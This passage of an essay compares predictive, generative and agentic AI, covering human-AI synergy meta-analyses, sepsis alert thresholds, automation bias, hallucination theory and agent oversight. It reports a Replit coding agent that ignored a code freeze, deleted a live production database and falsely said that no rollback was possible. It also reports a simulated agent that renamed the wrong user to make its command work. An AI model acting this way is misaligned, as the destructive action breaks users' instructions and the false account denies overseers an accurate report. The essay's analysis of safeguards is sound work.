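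The review tested a moderator called "AI type", but its categories were not the four kinds. Synergy was −0.59 for shallow models, which are simpler statistical techniques, −0.02 for deep learning, and −0.15 for "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which researchers only simulate an AI. Augmentation was almost the same for shallow and deep models, at +0.58 and +0.60. The shallow and deep categories are closer to Rystrøm and colleagues' distinction between glass-box and black-box systems. A deep-learning model may classify an X-ray or write a poem, so a difference between shallow and deep models may lie entirely within the predictive kind.

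### The same question for generative systems alone

A successor to the review allows a more direct comparison between kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes this review, which AI agents carry out and keep up to date. It includes only experiments on generative systems and leaves out simple predictive models, rule-based aids and simulated AI. By 26 October 2026, the agents had extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Only 171 of these effects included a measurement of the AI working alone, which is needed to calculate synergy.

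The earlier review consisted mostly of systems that weren't generative, and the two share almost no studies. Their results are nevertheless similar (95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets):

| | 2024 review: mostly not generative | 2026 review: only generative |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

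If the reviews are independent, the difference in augmentation is −0.11 (interval about −0.24 to +0.02) and the difference in synergy is −0.12 (interval −0.35 to +0.11). Chance could explain either difference. This is the best evidence so far for keeping a single category, since pooling predictive and generative systems would have given roughly the right answer about both types.

This evidence is far from conclusive, though, because the intervals are also consistent with differences large enough to matter. The reviews also differ in much more than the kind of AI, since their experiments come from different years and involve different tasks and participants. For example, better models and harder tasks could have offset each other and hidden a real difference between kinds.

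Sampling error accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in augmentation in the 2024 review, and about 7 per cent in the 2026 review of generative AI. If mixing kinds of AI had been the main reason results disagreed, a review of one kind should have found much more agreement. This suggests that "generative AI" is itself a very mixed category. The percentages don't prove that the spread of results stayed the same, because they are shares of the total variation and depend on how precise the studies are.

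A few differences between the reviews could reflect real differences between kinds of AI. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but with generative systems, people gained more when it did. Perhaps people can make better use of an explanation in ordinary language than of a chart showing which factors drove a score. Paid online workers also benefited less than other participants in the 2026 review, while the 2024 review found no significant difference. But Vaccaro and colleagues call their moderator analyses exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of these results may be flukes.

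The method adds uncertainty of its own. A second AI agent, built on a model from another company, checked samples of 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The human checks were also small, and the researchers did them themselves. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a broader test in which eight language models extracted hundreds of thousands of data points in under an hour. A person would have needed more than 6,500 hours, but the models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable. Papers usually give the sample size, but identifying the kind of system or its degree of autonomy often takes judgement, so errors are more likely in the information needed to compare kinds of AI.

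### Trust in robots, chatbots and hidden software

Trust may depend more than performance does on the kind of AI system. In a 2020 review of empirical research, Glikson and Woolley sorted AI by form into robots, virtual agents such as chatbots, and software embedded in something else, where users may not notice it. Trust in robots tended to start low and grow, while trust in virtual agents and embedded software more often started high and fell.

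If this pattern is real, pooling could hide it completely, because rising trust in a hospital's delivery robot and falling trust in its chatbot could cancel out in the average.

But only the robots in this scheme correspond to one of the four kinds. A chatbot may follow a fixed script or run on a language model, and embedded software may score patients or draft notes. The review also came out before most people had used a language model, so early trust in today's chatbots may develop differently.

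The studies behind the pattern also may not all have measured trust. Some measured how much people liked a machine or what they thought of AI in general, and someone may well like a robot without relying on it. More recent research covers voice assistants, medical software, robots and teaching tools, but researchers still define trust in many ways. Some now suggest adapting the measure of trust to how humanlike a system seems. That could make each study more accurate, but it would make kinds of AI harder to compare, because a difference in trust between robots and risk scores might come from the questionnaires.

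### When the label changes the answer

Even a perfect questionnaire might measure people's reactions to the term it uses for a system. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested this in two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants. The first compared ten terms that researchers had used for systems that make or support decisions, including "algorithm", "robot", "computer program", "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model". Participants rated properties such as how complex, familiar, controllable and humanlike the system seemed. They also judged whether people or the system would do better at tasks such as diagnosing patients or predicting reoffending.

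The second experiment reused short stories from a well-known study by Lee, in which an algorithm or a human manager made a decision about employees. Lee found that people considered the algorithm less fair and trusted it less than the manager when it hired or evaluated staff. The differences were smaller and not statistically significant for assigning work and scheduling shifts. Langer and colleagues kept the stories but varied the word for the system.

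The terms used for the system affected how people perceived it, including how complex it seemed, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Two teams could therefore study the same software, call it different things and get different results.

The effect is probably strongest in studies like these, in which participants know little about the system except its name. A nurse who has used a sepsis score for a year knows how often it raises a false alarm, and is unlikely to trust it more because the hospital starts calling it AI. But much research on attitudes to AI relies on short descriptions of imaginary systems. Reviewers comparing kinds of AI in such studies need to record the exact words that participants read.

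### The missing test

None of these reviews compared the four kinds directly. The 2024 review coded the task and the technique, *AutoAnalysis* covers only one kind, and Glikson and Woolley compared forms. Autonomy has been studied even less. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so autonomy hardly varied.

A better test would compare kind of AI, task and autonomy as moderators in the same analysis. The researchers should preregister it by publishing their hypotheses, coding rules and plan for the main analysis before they see the results. Two people should code each study independently, without knowing its result. The researchers should also record whether people or the AI did better alone, because that mattered most in the 2024 review.

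In simplified form, the analysis would be:

effect = average + kind + task + autonomy + relative ability + unexplained variation

The important comparison is how much the unexplained variance falls when researchers add each moderator. Suppose the variance of 1.19 for synergy in the 2024 review falls to 1.07 when researchers sort the studies by kind of AI alone. Kind then appears to explain 10 per cent of the variation. Suppose also that task, autonomy and relative ability together reduce the variance to 0.83. If adding kind reduces it only to 0.82, the four-way scheme adds almost nothing, and its apparent effect came from differences in task, autonomy or ability. If adding kind reduces it to 0.60, the scheme explains variation that the other moderators do not.

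The researchers would also have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, perhaps 0.1 standard deviations. Without such a threshold, someone who favors a single AI category could treat any uncertain result as proof that the kinds are alike. The comparison of the two reviews could be misread this way because its interval for synergy includes both zero and a difference of 0.35.

There may not be enough existing studies. The usual advice is to have at least ten studies for each coefficient, and comparing the four kinds of AI takes three coefficients, so that comparison alone needs at least thirty studies. Task and relative ability add one coefficient each, and a simple three-step measure of autonomy (advises, acts after approval, acts alone) adds two, which raises the minimum to seventy.

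Some combinations of features are also rare. Few people use a purely predictive system to create anything, and most robots act without asking first. Other features also vary with the type of task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance as they worked, and only one of them involved a creation task. Pooling more studies wouldn't separate the effects of features that usually occur together, but researchers could still compare predictive and generative systems within decision tasks, where both are common.

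New experiments would separate the moderators better. Researchers could follow Cabrera and colleagues in keeping the interface and the AI's accuracy constant, but vary the system instead of the task. For example, they could randomly assign doctors to receive a risk score from a specialised predictive model or a general-purpose language model, with the same label on the screen. Half of each group would have to approve a simulated order before it went ahead, and the other half could only cancel it afterwards. If performance depended on the approval rule but was the same for both models, a scale of autonomy would be more useful than the distinction between predictive and generative systems. If performance differed between the models under both rules, researchers would have a good reason to study the two kinds separately, at least for that task.

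## Who decides and who checks: predictive and generative systems

Predictive and generative systems may also differ in how people find out that an output is wrong. In the imaginary hospital, the sepsis score and the drafted note both go to a staff member who can overrule them. But checking a number takes different work from checking a page of prose, and people discover the mistakes at different times.

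### From a score to a patient

A hospital's sepsis software alerts a nurse when a patient's score reaches 30, a threshold the hospital's managers chose. One patient's score rises to 31, so the nurse gets an alert. The nurse can examine the patient, but can't tell from the score alone whether the alert is right. If the patient is well, the mistake takes some of the nurse's time and perhaps leads to a blood test. Another patient has early sepsis but a score of 29. The software issues no alert, so nobody has a particular reason to check on that patient, and the mistake shows only when the patient gets worse.

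Managers who choose a threshold are choosing between these two mistakes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing staff the scores. By the definition the model was built to predict, 5,832 of the visits involved sepsis. Their results imply roughly these numbers for two thresholds:

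| | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold, catching 60 per cent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, alert | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Sepsis, no alert (missed case) | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| No sepsis, alert (false alarm) | 37,300 | 14,000 |
| No sepsis, no alert | 155,400 | 178,700 |

The higher threshold spares staff about 23,300 false alarms but misses 1,300 more cases, which is one extra missed case for every 18 false alarms avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary examination. If a false alarm costs C and a missed case costs M, the hospital keeps its expected losses lowest by acting whenever the probability of sepsis exceeds:

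C ÷ (C + M)

A hospital that considers a missed case 18 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore act when the probability of a case reaches about 5 per cent. Managers can't apply this rule to Epic's scores until they find out how much risk each score represents among their own patients, because a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60 per cent risk.

### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's model, most of them without doing this. The best-known check is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model produced alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 cases. It also added little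 to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the 843 cases it caught were in patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

The evaluation measured the model's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to differences in how the two sides identified sepsis and which scores they included. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and excluded scores from after a doctor had acted.

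Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits. It outperformed the first version in all four of the health systems they studied, but its results varied:

| Health system | AUC | Score that caught 60 per cent of cases | Share of patients with alerts who had sepsis |
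|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40 per cent of its cases. A finding about one predictive system may therefore not hold even for the same product in another city. Any claim about the accuracy of "the Epic model" also needs to name the version, because in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

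The result also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and most evaluations use each patient's highest one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same hospital stays, using the model's second version without local tuning. Counting by patient gave 6 false alerts for every true one and an AUC of 0.86. Counting by prediction, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, gave 24 false alerts for every true one and an AUC of 0.62.

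Hospitals often respond to false alarms by muting further alerts for a few hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that muting alerts after an early false alarm can block a later correct one.

### Believing the machine

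The nurse is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but people who use automated advice are prone to automation bias: they accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

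These figures probably exaggerate the problem in everyday practice, since few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40, but they do show that expertise protects people only partly. A language model used as a scorer can give reasons for its score, but these may not help much. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

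People can also trust a system too little. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which some employment caseworkers received a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, and largely ignored it. Too much and too little trust can occur on the same hospital ward. A nurse worn down by false alarms may dismiss an alert, yet take the absence of one as a sign that a patient is well.

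### Predictions that change the outcome

A person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a good forecast, because taking it doesn't affect the rain. Kleinberg and colleagues used this example to argue that many policy decisions require only prediction. A sepsis alert is different because it is meant to change what happens.

This makes the alerts hard to evaluate. Suppose a model flags 100 patients who would all develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent it in 40 of them. Although the model made no mistakes, the hospital's records will show 60 correct alerts and 40 false alarms, and they would show more false alarms if the treatment worked better.

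The bias can also run the other way. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used includes only patients for whom a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, a patient who would not otherwise have counted may become a case, making the alert appear correct. The researchers found no change from the hospitals' earlier sepsis rates, which is somewhat reassuring. But the first version was already issuing alerts at all four sites, so the earlier rates may contain the same bias.

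A model can learn from the doctors it is supposed to warn. The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. When Kamran and colleagues counted only its scores from before treatment, its AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47, worse than chance. Using the definition of sepsis the second version was trained on, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they counted only its scores from before a doctor ordered cultures or antibiotics. But its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which is another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

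Hospitals can avoid these distortions by testing a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, but a silent test can't show whether alerts save lives. One hospital study found 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis after alerts began. Dutta and colleagues warn, however, that staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have recorded milder cases, which alone would lower the death rate. Randomly choosing which wards receive the alerts would provide better evidence.

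### Against predictive optimisation

Some critics think that many predictive systems shouldn't be used to make decisions about people at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines "predictive optimisation" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The definition covers a college that admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades, but not one that requires a minimum test score or trains software to imitate its admissions officers.

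Developers promote such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws that undermine these claims, and argue that fixing them would remove what made the systems attractive. One flaw is that developers often can't measure what they care about. Optum, a health company, predicted costs to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but people with poor access to care can be very ill and cost little. Another flaw is the lack of any way to contest a decision. In the Netherlands, an algorithm led to 30,000 parents being wrongly accused of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data. Employing staff to hear appeals properly would use up much of the money that automation was meant to save.

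Wang and colleagues looked for the seven flaws in eight systems, including tools for bail, hiring and child protection, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that developers should have to show that a tool isn't harmful, whereas until now campaigners have had to show that it is. They chose the eight systems for their importance, so the results don't show how common the flaws are in lesser-known ones.

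One defence of predictive systems is that the alternative is often a person's judgement, which may be worse. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) revisits the psychologist Paul Meehl's finding that simple statistical rules predict people's behaviour at least as well as experts do. A later review of 136 comparisons found that mechanical methods were clearly better in 46 per cent and clinicians in fewer than 6 per cent, while the rest were close.

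Recht argues that this is almost true by definition. Suppose 20 per cent of parolees with a certain record reoffend, and a forecaster who knows only that record has to give each of them a probability p. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between p and what happened (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), so a lower score is better. The average is:

0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p²

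The expected squared error is lowest, at 0.16, when the predicted probability p is 0.2, the group's actual rate. A parole officer with the same information who predicts 0.5 for everyone scores 0.25. As long as the future resembles the past and only averages count, nobody with that information can expect to do better than by predicting the group's rate.

This answers only part of the case against predictive optimisation. It shows that officials usually have no reason to expect better forecasts from experts, but even an accurate forecast of medical costs is a poor guide to medical need. Recht also limits the finding to questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data, and warns that relying on rules can erode expertise and remove discretion. The finding does not require machine learning. A parole tool from 1928 counted how many of 21 favourable facts applied to a prisoner, and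 Wang and colleagues note that formulas people can work out by hand often match machine learning.

Recht and all four critics have since agreed, in a paper written with Liu and many others, that institutions should treat a prediction as an intervention and judge it by what happens to people. Results by that standard are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, while a system for predicting school dropout in Wisconsin seems to have had little or no effect.

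The burden of proof should probably also depend on who suffers from a false alarm. For a hospital patient, a false alarm may mean an unnecessary blood test. A defendant whom a risk tool wrongly rates as dangerous may spend months in jail, and the mistake may go unnoticed because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. A finding that a hospital uses risk scores safely therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about courts, though both use predictive systems.

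### From a draft to a medical record

Unlike the nurse with the score, the doctor who signs an AI-drafted note can check every statement in it, but only against memory of the conversation unless the hospital keeps the recording. An invented penicillin allergy may be discovered only years later, when the patient sees the record or a doctor asks about the reaction. Until then, the patient may get second-choice antibiotics.

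Checking is harder still when there is no single correct output. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), a Dutch hospital study, includes the case of a patient who had recently had norovirus and was due to send in a stool sample. The draft reply advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician's reply sympathised with the patient, advised waiting four weeks and explained what would follow if the result was high. In a measure of how many words the two texts share, the added sympathy would count as a larger difference than the change from three weeks to four, even though the change in timing is the one that matters medically.

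For the same reason, it is hard to learn much from how often people use the drafts. Clinicians in the study started from the draft for 529 of 919 messages and kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227. The other drafts may have been wrong, or just not what the clinician would have written.

Sepsis has no single correct definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same hospital visits and found 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases. But once a hospital has chosen a definition, a computer can apply it to every patient. No comparable rule can determine whether a reply to a patient is good, so someone has to read it.

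A doctor can spot a contradiction by reading the draft, such as a note that records both a healthy appendix and its removal ten years ago. A false statement that fits the rest of the note is harder to spot, and the doctor has to check it against the recording, a test result or the patient's account. Omissions are harder still, because nothing on the page draws attention to them. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Checking also takes time. Clinicians in one simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, whereas in another comparison the software took about a minute to write up a 15-minute consultation.

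### Why a generator's errors resemble a classifier's

The invented allergy is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that such errors are mathematically related to the errors of a system that sorts cases into two classes, as a sepsis alert does.

They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training data and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. An item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ E, where E is the number of possible errors, and as an "error" otherwise. If the model gets a share m of the items wrong, the probability that it produces an error when generating text is at least:

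2m − V ÷ E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration: the gap between how often the model generates statements from above the cut-off and how often they appear in the training data. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Suppose a share a of all the errors lies above the cut-off. There are a × E of them and each has a probability greater than 1 ÷ E, so the model generates one of them with a probability of at least a.
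2. Suppose a share b of the training text lies below the cut-off. A model that imitates this text well must generate statements from below the cut-off about as often, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for at most V ÷ E of this, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of no more than 1 ÷ E. The rest must be errors.
3. The model therefore generates errors with a probability of at least a + b − V ÷ E − δ. Since half the test consists of errors and half of valid statements, m is (a + b) ÷ 2, so a + b is 2m.

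A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so V ÷ E is about 0.005. If a model gets 20 per cent of such a test wrong and δ is 0.02, it will give a wrong date at least 37 per cent of the time. Birthdays are difficult because they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong immediately after pre-training.

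This is a reason to study the two kinds together, since whatever makes statements hard to classify, such as too few examples or an unsuitable model, also leads to false statements in generated text. But the formula gives only a minimum error rate, so a model that does well on the test could still generate many errors. The result also applies to models that imitate their training data closely, and not to a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know", which would never hallucinate.

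The theory also assumes that someone has already separated valid statements from errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version, a fact was anything the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it produced a statement that wasn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version allows any division into valid and false statements, but a doctor checking a note still has to find out what the patient said.

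### How well people catch generated errors

There is little controlled evidence on this. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), six doctors wrote notes for the same cases both by hand and with AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found invented content in one, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed this content, and the least experienced left it in.

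In a sample this small, detecting five out of six is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. A splint is also easier to remember than the dose of a tablet. The audit also found six drafts with omissions. The same item was missing from 21 of the 36 notes that doctors had written by hand for those cases. The study takes this as a sign that the items weren't important, but it could also mean that doctors and software overlook the same things.

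The link with experience matches the mammogram experiment. Fluent prose might worsen automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

### Which checks carry over

Dratsch and colleagues' method would work for both kinds of system. A hospital could put known errors into practice drafts, as the researchers put wrong ratings beside mammograms, and count how many the staff catch. If it used the same doctors, a similar number of errors and equally serious consequences in both tests, it could also find out whether people trust prose more than scores.

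Silent testing also works for a program that drafts notes, but it takes more work. The program can draft notes that no one uses while doctors write their own, and people then have to compare the two. Software could mark the 198,494 visits in Dutta and colleagues' study, whereas a hospital could afford to have doctors mark perhaps a few hundred notes.

Thresholds also work for generative systems, but only in part. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, so that answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. If a mistake loses 9 points, t is 0.9. The sepsis rule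 gives the same result if the harm of a wrong answer is 9 and the harm of withholding a right one is 1: 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. A note-drafting program could use such a threshold to mark doubtful statements for the doctor. But the probabilities have to be reliable, and the training that follows pre-training to make a model more useful can make them less reliable. A note also contains many statements, and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date of onset, so one threshold wouldn't suit them all.

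Hospitals can check a predictive system's sepsis scores against later events, but this mostly doesn't work for a generative system's notes. Within days, a hospital usually knows which patients developed sepsis, even if treatment has made the scores harder to judge. No later event shows whether a patient mentioned chest pain on Tuesday. Careful reading before use is a good check on a note but a poor one on a score, because a nurse can't tell from the number 29 whether the patient has sepsis. Similarly, patients who read their own records can spot an allergy they don't have, but can't tell that their score should have been higher.

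Nothing prompts a person to look for missed cases or omissions, so the remedy for both is to check random samples. A hospital can take a random sample of patients who had no alert and have a doctor review their records for sepsis. It can also compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations, if it has kept the recordings and has the patients' permission.

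## Who decides and who checks: agentic and embodied systems

Checking a sample of outputs works for scores and notes partly because a person usually decides whether to act on each output before it affects the patient. Agentic and embodied systems can act without that person. People therefore have to do more of their checking in advance, by deciding what the system may do, or while it works, by stopping it.

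### The agent's loop

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with tools that repeatedly acts, senses the result and adapts. A person sets the task, answers questions and authorises any action that needs approval. An agent running the same loop arranged Ms Ahmed's interview. The hospital's follow-up agent reads the patient's record, plans a repeat kidney test and generates the order, which the scaffolding runs only if the agent has permission. The agent then reads the confirmation or error message before planning the next step.

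An agent can notice a mistake when it reads the result of a step. A mistake it misses becomes part of the information it uses for the next step. For example, an agent that confuses last year's kidney test result with this week's may book an unnecessary appointment and then write to the patient about it, and each step will look sensible given the one before.

How much harm a mistake can do depends on the agent's authority, meaning what it may change, spend, send or move. Suppose the agent confuses two patients with the same surname. If it can only read records, a doctor gets a summary of the wrong patient. If it can order tests, the wrong patient has blood drawn, and if it can prescribe, the wrong patient takes a drug. The model makes the same mistake each time, but with different permissions from the hospital. Authority is also separate from autonomy. The agent that fills cancelled appointments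 works without asking anyone, but it can do little except move appointments.

### A hundred steps in a row

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and a failure at one step makes failure at the others neither more nor less likely, the probability that all n steps succeed is:

pⁿ

If each step of a task succeeds 99 per cent of the time, ten steps will all succeed about 90 per cent of the time, but a hundred steps will all succeed only about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9 per cent increases the figure for a hundred steps to about 90 per cent. A small improvement in a model can therefore make a long task practical.

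Real agents can do better than this formula predicts because they correct some of their mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes four errors out of five, only 0.2 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and a hundred-step task succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. People correct mistakes too. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would therefore exclude most of these tasks.

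Errors also cluster. In an extreme case, an agent misunderstands one task in a hundred so badly that every step fails, and does the other 99 perfectly. Its steps are still 99 per cent reliable on average, but 99 per cent of its tasks succeed, instead of the 37 per cent expected if errors were independent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents at the company, allows a rough check of whether every hour of work carries the same independent risk of failure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the study's estimates for October. Without human help, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If the risk were the same and independent for every hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, giving 21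 per cent for the longer tasks instead of 35. The March estimates show the same pattern. Agents completed 23 per cent of the shorter tasks and 13 per cent of the longer ones, where squaring predicts 5 per cent.

Long tasks therefore go better than the formula implies. This could be due to repairs, clustering, or researchers handing over long tasks only when they expect the agent to manage them.

The formula also assumes that a task succeeds if all its steps do. Miehling and colleagues cite an agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't find a particular user, so it renamed another user to match. The command worked, so a tester counting error messages would have recorded no failure, even though the agent could carry on with the wrong person.

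### The deletion of a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an agent made by Replit. Lemkin described in ordinary language what the app should do, and the agent wrote and changed the code. According to SaaStr's published account, after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's live production database, which held 1,206 executive records and over 1,196 company profiles.

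Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software, and had repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters. By SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. It then falsely stated that it had destroyed every version of the database and that no rollback was possible. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and also reverses changes to the database. SaaStr eventually recovered its data.

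The agent's false claim about rollback was probably a hallucination, like an invented allergy in a clinical note. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" and "lied", but also reports a simpler explanation for the claim, which is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. This doesn't explain the deletion, which was possible only because the app used one database for both testing and live data. SaaStr hadn't realised that the database was shared.

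The eleven warnings were text for the model to read, which may have made a deletion less likely but left the agent able to carry one out. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, seems to have seen the problem this way. In a post of 20 July, reproduced by NDTV, he called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit soon announced separate databases for development and live data, with the agent restricted to the development one by default. It also announced one-click restoration, access to the documentation for the agent, and a mode for planning without risk to users' code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a code freeze.

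### Approval, limits, logs and undoing

Requiring approval for every action would probably have saved the database, but it is slow. If the follow-up agent takes 100 actions and a doctor spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checks take 50 minutes, which may be longer than the work would take by hand. The doctor is also likely to read the sixtieth request less carefully than the first.

Asking for approval only when an action has serious consequences takes less of people's time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic, in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had one decision to make instead of dozens. But a person who sees only the last step may approve an error from an early one. A doctor asked to confirm a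 clinic appointment won't notice that the agent misread the date of the kidney test unless the request shows the result and its date.

Limits on an agent's authority work even when nobody is watching. With separate databases, Replit's agent could have generated the same command without destroying the live data. But someone has to grant wider access when the agent needs it, and SaaStr recommends that such access be explicit and temporary. Limits also don't prevent mistakes in what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that may order only two kinds of blood test can still order them for the wrong patient.

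Logs let people find out what an agent did without relying on the agent's own description, which in SaaStr's case was wrong about the most urgent question. They don't directly prevent mistakes, but they are necessary for undoing them. Dignum and Dignum point out that other agents may act on a bad result, and that the user may notice only many steps later, when someone has to work out what originally went wrong and which actions to reverse. An agent avoids these problems if it stops and asks when it can't find a suitable action.

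Undoing an action works well in databases, where a computer can store the earlier state, but less well once the effects leave the computer. The hospital can cancel a wrongly booked appointment, but it can't recall a letter that has frightened the patient. A sensible policy would let the follow-up agent book and cancel appointments freely, but require it to record everything it does and get approval before sending letters or ordering blood tests.

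These lessons probably carry over from a coding agent to a hospital agent, which supports treating agentic systems as a distinct kind of AI. But they also apply to people. A new employee with permission to delete the live database is a danger too, and companies restricted such permissions long before they had AI agents.

### Success at 79 per cent and 25 per cent

OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that agentic systems are a single kind. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October 2026, the company's agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, compared with 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs trained models and serves them to users.

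If a study contained equal numbers of both tasks, its average would be 52 per cent, which describes neither task. People who argue for studying the four kinds separately find this problem in studies of "AI" as a whole, but here it occurs within one kind. A manager who knew only that a system was agentic would have little idea whether it would do the job.

Defenders of the kinds can answer that success was likely to depend on the task, and that a kind needs to support only some general findings. These might include findings about oversight, because any agent needs limits on its authority. But the two tasks require different limits. An agent can monitor a training run with read-only access, whereas serving code is useful only if someone eventually deploys it. Mistakes may also be noticed at different times. If the monitoring agent misses a problem, expensive computing time may be wasted before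 anyone notices, much as a missed case of sepsis shows up late, whereas engineers can test faulty code before release. Monitoring might therefore need the closer check despite its higher success rate.

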